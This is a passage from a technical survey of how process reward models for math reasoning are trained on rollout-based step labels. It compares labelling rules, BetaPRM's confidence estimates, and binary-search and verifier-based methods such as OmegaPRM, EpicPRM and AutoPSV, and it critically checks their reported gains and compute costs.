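The simplest way to make hard labels stricter is to require more than one success. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, give the general rule that a step is correct if its number of successes exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the usual hard label. With eight rollouts and $\delta = 1$, a step with $q_t = 0.1$ gets a 1 in 19% of cases instead of 57%, while a step with $q_t = 0.5$ still gets a 1 in 96%.

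If the threshold is a fixed count, the labels still become more lenient as N grows. A threshold set as a fraction of N avoids this. With enough rollouts, a rule of "more than half" separates steps with $q_t$ above 0.5 from those below it. But this rule rejects valid steps in any problem that the completer usually fails.

Pairwise labels compare two alternative next steps after the same prefix. The OmegaPRM team could form such pairs because their method stores several continuations of one prefix. Suppose the completer's success rate is $q_A$ after step A and $q_B$ after step B. Imagine one rollout from each. If only one succeeds, its step wins, and if both succeed or both fail, each step has half a chance of winning. The probability that A wins is then

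$$q_A(1-q_B) + \tfrac12\big[q_Aq_B + (1-q_A)(1-q_B)\big] = \tfrac12(1+q_A-q_B).$$

When both steps had at least one success, the team used this formula with the measured fractions in place of the true rates. They then trained the PRM so that the difference between its two scores predicted the preference. The remaining problem is the same for both steps, so its difficulty affects them about equally. But a preference shows only which step is better, and both may be valid or both invalid.

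*GenPRM* compares a step with the one before it. Its team noticed that many steps with a success rate above zero were nonetheless wrong, and reasoned that a good step should make the right answer easier to reach. They divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it and label the step 1 if

$$\frac{K_t/N}{K_{t-1}/N} \ge 0.8.$$

For the first step, the denominator is the success rate on the problem alone. Once a step's success rate reaches zero, the team sets the rates of all later steps to zero.

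The pens example from the previous section shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The invalid step "25% of 36 is 8" has two successes in eight rollouts, and the valid step before it has seven.

| Rule | Label for "25% of 36 is 8" | What decides the label with unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | 1 | Whether q is above 0 |
| More than half succeed | 0 | Whether q is above 0.5 |
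| Raw fraction | 0.25 | The value of q |
| Pairwise, against a correct discount with seven successes | 0.19 chance of winning | The difference between the two steps' q |
| Relative change of at least 0.8 | 0 (the ratio is 0.29) | How far q falls at this step |

On *ProcessBench*, *GenPRM* scored an F1 of 75.2 with the relative rule and 73.2 with the any-success rule. The relative rule's score depended on the cut-off for the ratio. Cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave 73.5, and a cut-off of 1, which allows no step to lower the success rate, gave 72.3. A version based on the difference between the two rates scored 74.1 to 74.3.

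Sampling noise is a likely reason why the strictest cut-off did worst. If a harmless step leaves the true success rate at 0.5, the rate measured with 64 rollouts before and after the step still falls in about 46% of cases, and the strict rule then marks the step wrong. The 0.8 cut-off reduces this error rate to about 10%. With only eight rollouts, the same cut-off would wrongly mark the step in 31% of cases, so relative labels need more rollouts than the usual hard labels.

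The two-point advantage is modest evidence for the relative rule. *GenPRM* compared the cut-offs on *ProcessBench* itself, and the best of several settings on a test set tends to look slightly better than it is. *GenPRM* also discarded every solution whose labels conflicted with a language model's judgments, about half of the total, which probably reduced the differences between rules.

### Conflicting results on hard and soft labels

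Soft labels worked best in the OmegaPRM experiments. The team trained one PRM with each kind of label and measured how often each one classified individual steps correctly. Accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels, 64.2% with pairwise labels and 63.3% with hard labels. The test set was small and used problems from the MATH test split. The team did not report its exact size or who labelled it.

Zhang and colleagues reached a different result when they trained on 3 million samples, with eight rollouts per step, and tested against the human labels of *ProcessBench*. Hard and soft labels both gave an F1 of 40.2. The team then kept only the solutions for which a language model acting as judge agreed with the rollouts about where the first error was. Training on the remaining 1.5 million samples raised F1 to 66.5 with hard labels but only to 49.3 with soft ones. In Best-of-8 selection, filtering raised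 accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2% with hard labels and left it at 65.4% with soft ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds on the unfiltered data, in steps of 1/8. F1 fell from 40.2 at a threshold of 0 to 36.6 at 1/2 and 29.5 at 7/8. Best-of-8 accuracy fell too, though only from 65.5% to 64.4%. They therefore recommend counting a step as correct if any rollout succeeds.

Filtering helps hard labels more because it changes what they mean. After filtering, a 1 means that the step passed both the rollout test and the judge's check, so it is much closer to a label for validity. The soft label is still a success rate, so a valid first step in a hard problem may keep a label of 0.3 even though the judge found nothing wrong with it. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that labels below 1 on valid steps make it harder for a PRM to separate valid steps from invalid ones, and that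 fractions out of eight are crude anyway.

The Zhang team also trained the two kinds of PRM with different losses, cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones. Sun and colleagues tried both losses on soft labels, and the results depended on the model they trained. With a DeepSeek model, beam search solved 46.8% of MATH500 problems after training with cross-entropy and 42.6% after training with squared error. With a Qwen model, squared error did slightly better, with 56.0% against 55.2%. The Zhang team's PRMs were also Qwen models, so the loss probably doesn't explain a 17-point gap in F1.

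The cut-off that turns a PRM's scores into verdicts may matter more. A PRM trained on hard labels learns to predict $1-(1-q_t)^N$, which rises with $q_t$. If it could tell all prefixes apart, it would rank steps in the same order as a PRM trained on soft labels, but the two would still disagree about which steps are wrong. With N = 8 and a cut-off of 0.5, the hard-label PRM flags steps with $q_t$ below about 0.08, while the soft-label PRM flags everything below 0.5, including valid steps in problems that the completer usually fails. Raising the labelling threshold also causes valid steps to be marked wrong. At a threshold of 7/8, a valid step with $q_t = 0.8$ gets a 1 at most about half the time. The cut-off can't be the whole explanation, though, because hard and soft labels performed equally well before filtering. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noise in the unfiltered labels hid the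 difference.

The OmegaPRM result is harder to interpret without knowing where the test labels came from. If they came from rollouts, the test measured how well each PRM predicts the completer's success, and K/N contains more information about that than a hard label does. If people supplied them, the result is evidence that soft labels can be better for judging steps. It could also have helped soft labels that the team removed problems the model never solved, since valid steps in those problems would have had soft labels near 0. The *ProcessBench* comparison is stronger evidence about finding invalid steps because people supplied its test labels, but it supports hard labels only when the data has been filtered.

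Part of the disagreement is about what a PRM should predict. *MM-PRM* (2025), a PRM for mathematics problems with images, uses soft labels because a success rate also reflects the difficulty of the problem and the completer's uncertainty. A threshold could misjudge a sound step in a confusing problem, while the fraction preserves finer distinctions. Zhang and colleagues object to soft labels for nearly the same reason, arguing that a valid step should get a 1 however hard the rest of the problem is. The chance of eventual success is useful if the PRM guides a search, but the effect of difficulty is unwanted if the PRM has to find errors. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* trains one model with two outputs, one for the correctness of the current step and one for the chance of eventual success. Only the second needs rollout labels, and the team tried both hard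 and soft ones, with eight rollouts per step.

### BetaPRM: a score with a measure of confidence

A soft label of 0.5 could come from one success in two rollouts or from 500 in 1,000, so the label alone does not show how reliable it is. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trains a PRM on soft labels, treats estimates near 0.5 as uncertain and argues that they influence training less, but this is true only while the PRM's own score is also near 0.5. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the PRM's logit is the score minus the label. If the PRM scores a step at 0.95, a label of 0.5 therefore pushes the score down strongly, whether or not the label is precise.

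BetaPRM predicts the success rate and its reliability separately. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduced it in May 2026. For each step, the model outputs a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, which describes how plausible each value of $q_t$ is. Two numbers define the curve. The mean $\mu_t$ is the expected success rate and serves as the usual PRM score. The concentration $\kappa_t$ controls how tightly the curve clusters around that mean. It works roughly like a number of imagined rollouts, so a mean of 0.75 with a concentration of 8 resembles having seen six successes and two failures. The standard deviation of the curve is

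$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{\kappa_t+1}}.$$

At a mean of 0.5, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05.

Training uses the counts K and N directly. If $q_t$ follows the predicted Beta distribution and K is a binomial draw given $q_t$, then averaging over all values of $q_t$ gives the Beta-Binomial probability

$$p(K \mid N, \alpha_t, \beta_t) = \binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha_t,\; N-K+\beta_t)}{B(\alpha_t,\beta_t)},$$

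where $\alpha_t = \mu_t\kappa_t$, $\beta_t = (1-\mu_t)\kappa_t$ and $B$ is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose the model predicts a mean of 0.5 for a step with 16 rollouts. With a concentration of 2, each of the 17 possible counts has a probability of 5.9%. With a very high concentration, eight successes have a probability of 19.6% and four successes 2.8%. A high concentration therefore lowers the loss when the count is close to the prediction and raises it when far away.

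Ordinary cross-entropy on K/N already equals the negative log-likelihood of the count under a binomial, divided by N and ignoring a constant. So the improvement Li and colleagues claim over fitting a PRM to that noisy fraction is smaller than it sounds. BetaPRM's main addition is the concentration. The binomial part of the model already accounts for luck in the 16 rollouts, so the concentration has to represent the PRM's uncertainty about $q_t$ itself. For example, the PRM may not distinguish two prefixes even though the completer succeeds much more often from one of them.

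The team also added a penalty to discourage confidence where the score and the count disagree. The penalty is the gap between $\mu_t$ and K/N, multiplied by $\kappa_t$ and a constant. During training, it can change only the concentration, so it does not pull the score towards the noisy fraction. Removing the penalty lowered selection accuracy by 1.0 point on average for one model.

For the main test, Li and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on VisualPRM400K, with 16 rollouts per step, and compared each with a standard PRM trained on the same fractions. Each PRM chose among 16 solutions to each problem from four benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, BetaPRM's choices were more accurate by 1.3, 1.5, 2.7 and 3.4 points for the four models. Some of this advantage comes from the selection rule, because the standard PRM picked the solution with the highest average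 score, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for each step whose $\sigma_t$ was above a limit.

BetaPRM was not clearly better at finding errors. On a benchmark with human step labels, its F1 was the same as the standard PRM's for one model, 0.7 and 1.2 points higher for two others, and 0.6 points lower for the fourth. This would be expected if the concentration measures confidence about the completer's chance of success, which helps choose between solutions but does not show whether a step is valid.

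The confidence estimate can also save computation when solutions are sampled in batches. Li and colleagues stopped sampling once the best solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise generated new endings from doubtful prefixes. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 solutions and slightly raised accuracy on all four benchmarks for both models. Accuracy was lower on every benchmark when they used a standard PRM and substituted $\sqrt{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}$ for the learned uncertainty. The substitute depends only on the score, so it treats every step with a score of 0.5 as equally uncertain.

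### Borrowing rollouts from the next step

Sun and colleagues try to make the estimate itself more precise without running more rollouts. Their method, ComMCS, uses the rollouts that the pipeline has already run from the next step. If the completer writes the next step, its success rate before that step equals the average of its success rates after all the steps it might write:

$$q_t = \mathbb{E}[q_{t+1}].$$

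The fraction measured after the next step is therefore also an unbiased estimate of $q_t$. It is noisier than the direct estimate, because it depends on which next step the completer happened to write. A weighted average of the two can still be more precise than either. With weights $c$ and $1-c$, its variance is

$$c^2\,\frac{q_t(1-q_t)}{N} + (1-c)^2\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[q_{t+1}(1-q_{t+1})]}{N} + \operatorname{Var}[q_{t+1}]\right).$$

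Suppose $q_t = 0.5$, N = 8, and success rates after the possible next steps have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best weights are about 0.68 on the current step and 0.32 on the next one. They reduce the standard error from 0.18 to 0.15, about the same as running 12 ordinary rollouts. Sun and colleagues found a smaller benefit in their own simulation, where eight rollouts did about as well as ten.

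The best weights depend on the true success rates, which are unknown. The method estimates them from the measured fractions and the PRM's prediction of how success rates vary after the next step, assuming those rates follow a bell curve. It then searches a list of candidate weights and keeps the original estimate if none appears to reduce the variance.

The team labelled 180,000 solutions with eight rollouts per step and trained PRMs with and without ComMCS. With the DeepSeek model, choosing among 32 solutions solved 25.8% of MATH500 problems with ComMCS and 23.6% without it. With the Qwen model, both versions solved 29.0%. On GSM8K, the Qwen model improved by 0.3 to 0.8 points, depending on the number of solutions. The gains are small but need no extra rollouts.

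The method could make errors harder to locate, though the team did not test this. In the pens example, giving the next step a weight of one third lowers the first step's label from 0.875 to 0.67, so a valid step loses credit because of a mistake in the step after it. The estimate is still unbiased when averaged over many possible next steps, but in any one flawed solution it spreads the drop in success rate over two steps.

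Sun and colleagues are right that the error in rollout estimates of $q_t$ comes mainly from variance rather than bias, but even a precise estimate of $q_t$ can be a poor guide to whether a step is valid. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from eight rollouts with the human labels in the PRM800K test set. They used seven Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The largest model's labels matched on 63.1%, a lower rate than for several much smaller models trained for mathematics. A large gap from the human labels remained at every number of rollouts they tested.

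## What rollouts cost, and how binary search finds the first error

Rollout labels save human effort but use a lot of computation. Labelling every step of an M-step solution with N rollouts per step takes about M × N rollouts. Rollouts from early steps are the longest, because a rollout from step 1 has to generate almost the whole solution. OmegaPRM uses binary search to reduce the number of steps that need rollouts. Later methods run fewer rollouts per step or replace them with a trained model.

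### The cost of labelling every step

Take a solution of 500 tokens in 10 steps of 50 tokens each, with eight rollouts per step. That makes 80 rollouts, though the eight after the last step have nothing left to write. Suppose each rollout is as long as the part of the solution it replaces. A rollout from step 1 then has 450 tokens, one from step 2 has 400, and one from step 9 has 50. One rollout from every step comes to 2,250 tokens, so eight come to 18,000, which is 36 times the length of the solution. For a solution of S tokens in M equal steps, the total is

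$$\frac{N\,S\,(M-1)}{2}.$$

If step length stays the same, S grows with M, so the number of rollout tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A solution with 20 steps of 50 tokens needs 76,000 tokens of rollouts, more than four times as many as one with 10 steps. Datasets differ a lot in the number and length of their steps. According to *From Static to Dynamic*, solutions in the *Math-Shepherd* data and PRM800K average six or seven steps of 32 to 46 tokens, while those in its own dataset average 11 steps of 65 tokens. With eight rollouts per step, a solution with six 40-token steps needs 4,800 tokens of rollouts, and one with eleven 65-token steps needs 28,600.

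Zhang and colleagues built 3 million training samples with eight rollouts per step. If we assume, for illustration, that the average solution had 10 steps of 50 tokens, labelling them all took about 216 million rollouts and 54 billion tokens, compared with 1.5 billion tokens to write the solutions. With 15 steps of the same length, the rollouts would come to 126 billion tokens. The step count is known for VisualPRM400K, the image-problem dataset from the previous section. Its 3.17 million steps, at 16 rollouts each, required about 51 million rollouts.

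An easy way to run fewer rollouts is to test the steps of a wrong solution in order and stop at the first step from which every rollout fails. Zhang and colleagues delete the steps after that point, so rollouts from them would add nothing to the training data. This sequential search tests about half the steps on average if first errors are spread evenly, but it still tests most of them when the error comes late.

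### OmegaPRM's binary search

OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, finds the first error by binary search. It starts with a solution whose final answer is wrong and runs N rollouts from the prefix that ends at the midpoint. If at least one rollout reaches the reference answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the chosen half until the remaining part is short enough to count as one step.

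The OmegaPRM team aimed to divide each solution into about 16 pieces, because most solutions in PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data have fewer than 20 steps. To do this, they stopped each search once the remaining part was shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution length.

Suppose a 16-piece solution goes wrong at piece 11, and no rollout recovers after that. The table shows the binary search, in which each probe tests one prefix with eight rollouts. The success counts are invented.

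| Probe | Rollouts start after piece | Successes in 8 rollouts (invented) | Pieces that could hold the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 9 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Every probe halves the number of candidates, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Four probes take 32 rollouts, while testing all 16 pieces takes 128. With M pieces and N rollouts per probe, the number of rollouts is $O(N \log M)$ instead of $O(NM)$, so doubling the number of pieces adds only one probe.

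The number of tokens saved depends on where the error is. If the 16 pieces have 500 tokens in total, labelling every piece takes 30,000 tokens, while the search in the table takes 5,750. If the error is in piece 1, the search moves towards the beginning, where rollouts are longest, and takes 12,250 tokens. If the error is in the last piece, it takes 3,750. The average over all 16 positions is 8,000 tokens, a little over a quarter of what labelling every piece takes.

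The search can also label pieces it never tested. In the example, a rollout succeeded after piece 10, so every earlier prefix can also lead to the right answer if the same pieces follow it. Pieces 1 to 10 therefore all get a hard label of 1. Only the four tested prefixes have soft labels.

Binary search needs a solution with a wrong answer, because otherwise there may be no error to find. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the same midpoint test on problems with images. It also adds about 180,000 solutions with correct answers and marks every step in them as correct. This takes no rollouts, but it labels any bad reasoning in those solutions as correct. The *ProcessBench* annotators found that right answers reached through bad reasoning were common in solutions to hard problems.

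### A tree of stored rollouts

A binary search also produces many new solutions. In the example, five of the eight rollouts after piece 8 reached wrong answers. Each of these is a complete wrong solution that shares its first eight pieces with the original, so a new search can start from it. OmegaPRM therefore keeps all rollouts in a tree. The root is the problem, each node is a prefix with the rollouts sampled from it, and each edge is a step or a run of consecutive steps.

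OmegaPRM adapts this design from the Monte Carlo tree search used in game programs. Go has at most 361 possible moves per turn, but a language model can write an unlimited number of next steps, so OmegaPRM searches only the steps the model has sampled. A language model can also finish a solution with little more computation than a single step takes, which makes it practical to test distant midpoints.

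The order of the searches matters because the team limited them to 100 per question. With four probes per search and eight rollouts per probe, that allows about 3,200 rollouts per question. OmegaPRM chooses from a pool of rollouts whose prefixes led to both successes and failures, prioritizing those that reached a wrong answer from a prefix where most rollouts succeed. The completer could have avoided those mistakes, and the team expected a PRM to be more useful if it learned to detect them. Lightman and colleagues had similarly given their annotators wrong solutions that looked convincing.

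For a rollout $r$ from prefix $s$, the preference is

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{\,1-\hat q(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L},$$

where $\hat q(s)$ is the fraction of successful rollouts from $s$ and $\text{len}(r)$ is the length of the rollout in tokens. The team set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. The first factor rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the success rate rises from 0 to 1. The second factor penalises long rollouts by 10% for every 500 tokens.

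If the method used only Q, it could keep returning to the same few prefixes. It therefore adds an exploration bonus,

$$U(s) = c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i n(s_i)}}{1+n(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the method has already selected a rollout from prefix $s$, the sum runs over all prefixes, and $c = 0.125$. The bonus is largest for prefixes that the method has rarely used. The next search starts from the rollout with the highest $Q+U$.

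Suppose the method has made 16 selections so far and is comparing two 250-token rollouts. The first comes from a prefix that has seven successes in eight and has already been used three times. This rollout has a Q of 0.87 and a U of 0.125, for a total of 0.995. The second comes from an unused prefix with one success in eight. Its Q is 0.52, but its U is 0.5, which brings its total to 1.02, so the method selects it next.

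After each search, the method adds the tested prefixes to the tree, updates their counts and puts new rollouts into the pool. It continues until it reaches the search limit or the pool is empty.

### Testing the claims for OmegaPRM

On the same computing budget, the older method of labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, 75 times as many. The OmegaPRM team then trained on a random sample of 1.5 million.

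Binary search explains a factor of about four for a 16-piece solution, and the OmegaPRM paper doesn't break down the rest of the difference. Reusing rollouts can't explain much of it, because that only avoids writing a new solution before each search, which saves one completion when the search itself takes 32. At eight rollouts per label, 200,000 labels take 1.6 million rollouts. Getting 15 million labels from the same number would require more than nine labels per rollout, but a search with 32 rollouts yields at most 16 labels, or one for every two rollouts. Shorter rollouts from deep in the tree could reduce the computation somewhat, but not nearly enough. The two totals may therefore be counts of different things, or the two runs may have differed in some other way.

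*MM-PRM*, which used a separate implementation of OmegaPRM, reported figures that provide a rough check. It allowed up to 1,000 rollouts for each of 10,000 problems and obtained about 747,000 labels, or 75 per problem. If every problem used its full budget, each label took about 13 rollouts on average, more than the eight needed to test each step directly. The search probably stopped earlier on many problems, so the real number may have been lower. But a 75-fold saving over eight rollouts per label would mean only about eight rollouts per problem, enough for a single probe in OmegaPRM. A saving of around fourfold is much more plausible.

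The other prominent claim is that OmegaPRM raised a version of Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500. The 51% is for one solution per problem, while the 69.4% comes from sampling 64 solutions and weighting the vote by the PRM's scores, as in the *Math-Shepherd* tests. Most of the improvement comes from the voting. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
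|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51 | 86.4 | 42.3 | 74.0 |
| Majority vote over 64 | 67.2 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |
| Vote weighted by a PRM trained on: | | | | |
| *Math-Shepherd* data | 67.2 | 92.7 | 57.4 | 90.5 |
| the team's own labels for every step | 67.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 91.4 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 92.9 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| OmegaPRM data | 69.4 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 92.2 |

On MATH500, plain voting accounts for 16.2 points of Gemini Pro's 18.4-point gain, and the PRM adds the other 2.2 points, or 11 problems. For Gemma 2, voting adds 12.4 points and the PRM another 3.5. The PRM trained on OmegaPRM data did best in all four columns, so it probably has a real advantage, but one much smaller than the headline gain.

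The comparison doesn't show that binary search produces better labels. OmegaPRM's training set had 1.5 million labels, while the team's step-by-step set had only 200,000 if it was the one from the efficiency test. OmegaPRM's advantage could then come from having more data, which would still be a benefit of efficient labelling but would be little evidence of the quality of individual labels.

### What the search assumes

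Binary search works only if the solution has a single turning point, with successes before it and failures after it. With exact probabilities, this holds. The success probability after step $t$ is an average over all the next steps that the completer might write, so it can't be lower than the contribution of any one of them:

$$q_t \ge \pi(s_{t+1} \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_t)\; q_{t+1}.$$

If $q_t = 0$ and the completer could have written the next step, then $q_{t+1}$ must also be 0. A solution with no chance of success therefore cannot regain one later.

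The condition that the completer could have written the next step can fail if a different model wrote the solution. *MM-PRM*, for example, sampled its completer's tokens from only the 50 most likely, or from fewer if a smaller set covered 90% of the probability. A completer with these settings might never write a particular correction, yet succeed easily once another model has written it. Without such limits, $q_t$ never reaches exactly 0. In practice, the search looks for the point where success becomes too rare for N rollouts to detect, and small success rates may rise from one step to the next.

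Sampling error can make the search pick the wrong piece even when the true success rate is above zero for every piece before the first error and zero from there on. Suppose the success rate in the 16-piece example is 0.2 after each of the first ten pieces and 0 from piece 11 on. All eight rollouts after piece 8 fail with probability $0.8^8$, or 17%. The search then moves to the first half and tests pieces 4, 6 and 7. If those probes succeed, it labels piece 8 as the first error, although that piece is valid. The search never returns to the second half, so it can't recover from the one unlucky probe at piece 8.

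Labelling every step would make this mistake easier to notice. If no rollouts succeeded after piece 8 but several did after pieces 9 and 10, that would suggest bad luck, because if the chance of success after piece 8 were really zero, no rollout from a later piece could succeed either. Binary search doesn't collect those later counts because it moves to earlier pieces once it sees a zero.

Sequential search is even more vulnerable to unlucky failures than binary search. It tests all ten valid prefixes before reaching the error and gets past them with probability 16%. Binary search tests only two of them, after pieces 8 and 10, and gets past both with probability 69%. Sequential search does better when the risk is a lucky success after an early error. If the error is in piece 1 and the completer still succeeds 5% of the time from every prefix that includes it, sequential search identifies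 piece 1 when its first eight rollouts all fail, which happens 66% of the time. Binary search identifies it only when all four of its probes fail, which happens 19% of the time.

More rollouts make unlucky failures rarer, and stopping at the first success limits the extra computation. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, applied binary search to lines of code with up to 20 completions per probe. If a completed program passed all the tests, they accepted the prefix and ran no more completions from it. At a success rate of 0.2, this takes about five completions on average, and the chance that every completion fails drops from 17% with eight rollouts to about 1%. A prefix with no chance of success still takes all 20. The method also doesn't produce soft labels, since it stops counting after one success.

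Dai and colleagues define a correct prefix as one that the model can extend, by any means, into a program that passes the tests. Their search therefore finds the line after which the model can no longer recover, which may come later than the line with the bug. This target is reasonable for their purpose of rewarding a generator for promising code during reinforcement learning, but less suitable for training a PRM to locate errors.

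In the pens example, two of eight rollouts recover from the mistake in step 2. A binary search over the four steps tests step 2 first, finds two successes and moves on to the second half. It then tests step 3, finds no successes and marks it as the first error, as the hard labels did. The search never tests step 1, so it can't detect the large fall at step 2 that the soft labels showed.

### Fewer rollouts where the answer is clear

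EpicPRM adjusts the starting point of the binary search and the number of rollouts to the difficulty of the problem. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, examined 22,000 wrong solutions and found that the first error tends to come earlier in harder problems. They estimate difficulty by running rollouts from the problem alone. Instead of starting at the midpoint, the search starts a quarter of the way through the solution if the success rate is very low, and three quarters of the way through if it is above about one half.

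To choose the number of rollouts per probe, the method first runs 16 rollouts from the problem, then adds more until at least 10 have succeeded. This gave between 16 and 72 rollouts in the team's efficiency test. The less often the completer solves a problem, the more rollouts each probe gets.

The team measured the compute used on 800 wrong solutions, which averaged about 10 steps each. The other two methods used a fixed 48 rollouts per probe.

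| Search | Steps tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| EpicPRM | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

On solutions of this length, ordinary binary search tested an average of 3.3 steps, 38% fewer than the 5.3 tested by sequential search, and generated 45% fewer tokens. The saving would be larger on solutions with more steps, or compared with a method that tests every step.

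EpicPRM used 64% fewer tokens than sequential search, mostly by running fewer rollouts. Adjusting the starting point saved only 81 probes in 800 solutions. The savings are relative to a baseline that uses a lot of compute. EpicPRM still averaged about 28 rollouts per probe, more than three times the eight that OmegaPRM used, though the extra rollouts make its estimates more precise.

EpicPRM uses a stricter label than OmegaPRM. It divides the success rate after a step by the success rate on the problem alone and marks the step wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. EpicPRM chose this cut-off after comparing the ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that people had marked wrong still led to successful rollouts. The stricter rule catches more of those steps, but it weakens the basis for binary search, because a success rate that falls below half its starting value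 can rise again, whereas a rate of exactly 0 cannot. If a valid but unusual step lowers the rate for a while, the search may stop there.

The method also weights each rollout by its average negative log-probability per token, instead of counting all rollouts equally. The stated aim is to reduce the effect of chance, but the formula as written gives more weight to rollouts to which the completer assigns lower probability per token. Random sampling already produces likely rollouts more often, so it isn't clear that any weighting is needed.

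The team labelled 50,000 steps, which took four A100 processors about 260 hours, or 75 seconds of processor time per label. They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on three datasets and tested it on *ProcessBench*. The average F1 was 35.5 with their data, 26.6 with the much larger *Math-Shepherd* data and 41.1 with the human-labelled PRM800K. This suggests that a small set of more careful rollout labels can train a better model than a large set of less careful ones.

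Adaptive Monte Carlo Search (AMCS), the method in *From Static to Dynamic*, sets the number of rollouts separately for each prefix. It starts with six and adds more, up to 32, while the estimated success rate remains uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the width of a confidence interval, which tends to be widest when about half the rollouts succeed. Prefixes with estimated success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, compared with 6.9 for rates below 0.2 and 7.1 for rates above 0.8.

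The method also sorts the rollouts from each prefix into three groups by their length and the completer's confidence. It then combines the groups' success rates, weighting each group by its size. With $k_j$ successes among $n_j$ rollouts in group $j$ and $n$ rollouts in total, the result is

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{k_j}{n_j} = \frac{\sum_j k_j}{n},$$

which is the ordinary fraction of successes. The grouping therefore affects only how many rollouts the method runs, not how it turns them into an estimate.

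AMCS gives extra rollouts to prefixes where they improve soft labels, but hard labels and binary search need them on prefixes where no rollout has succeeded yet. A prefix with three successes in six rollouts already has a hard label of 1, and more rollouts can't change it. If a prefix's true success rate is 0.2, seven rollouts will all fail 21% of the time, and AMCS usually stops at about seven.

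The downstream results are weak evidence of how good the method is. The team trained a PRM on about 200,000 solutions and reported up to 76.2% on MATH500 when the PRM guided a 9-billion-parameter generator. But the AMCS paper says the training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, so the PRM may have learned from the test problems.

### Replacing rollouts with a trained verifier

*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) labels steps without rollouts. It first trains an ORM, which it calls a verifier. The verifier's best prediction for an unfinished solution is the chance that it will end correctly, so its score $f_t$ after step $t$ estimates the success probability. Computing the scores for all steps takes only one pass over the solution.

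The method then looks at how much the score changes, relative to its previous value:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1}-f_t}{f_t}.$$

If the score falls by half or more, AutoPSV marks the new step and all later ones as wrong. In the pens example, the score from a verifier that matched the measured success rates would fall by 71% at step 2, from 0.875 to 0.25, so AutoPSV would correctly place the error there.

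The team compared how many tokens a model has to process to label one solution. On GSM8K, rollouts took 2,808 tokens and AutoPSV took 127, a 22-fold reduction. On MATH, where solutions averaged 16 steps, rollouts took 21,626 and AutoPSV took 273, a 79-fold reduction. The rollout figures are about what five rollouts per step would take, counting both the prefix and the continuation, so the gap would be wider with eight.

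These figures leave out the computation needed to create the verifier. For GSM8K, the team sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,473 questions to train it. At 126 tokens per solution, that is about 94 million tokens. Labelling the 75,000 or so solutions in the comparison would take about 210 million tokens with rollouts and 9.5 million with AutoPSV. When the training samples are included, rollouts use about twice as many tokens as AutoPSV, rather than 22 times as many. The ratio grows as the same verifier labels more solutions.

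AutoPSV's labels, which take less compute to produce, worked about as well for selecting solutions. Lu and colleagues trained PRMs on both kinds of label and had them choose among five solutions from three generators. AutoPSV's results ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.2 points better on GSM8K, and from 0.1 points worse to 0.4 points better on MATH. A new model trained only on AutoPSV's labels scored 1.3 to 2.7 points lower on GSM8K than the original verifier, so converting the scores into binary labels loses some information.

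The team tested whether falls in the verifier's score correspond to mistakes, using equations whose two sides do not match. At a cut-off of one half, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.90. This is encouraging, but arithmetic slips are among the easiest errors to recognise. Like rollouts, the verifier estimates the chance of success rather than whether a step is valid, so a mistaken assumption or a missing case might not change the score much, especially if many solutions that contain it still reach the right answer.

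Once trained, the verifier can label solutions without reference answers, which rollout labelling can't do. Lu and colleagues used it to label solutions to 7,000 additional problems without known answers and added them to the GSM8K training data. Selection accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.6 to 2.1 points for the three generators.

Labelling fewer solutions also reduces compute. Li and colleagues found that randomly discarding most of VisualPRM400K only slightly reduced the quality of the resulting PRM. Their selected 10% matched the full dataset, but the selection uses the rollout counts, so it shortens training without reducing the number of rollouts. A smaller random sample reduces both, because the solutions left out don't need rollouts.

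## Why a high success rate does not mean a valid step

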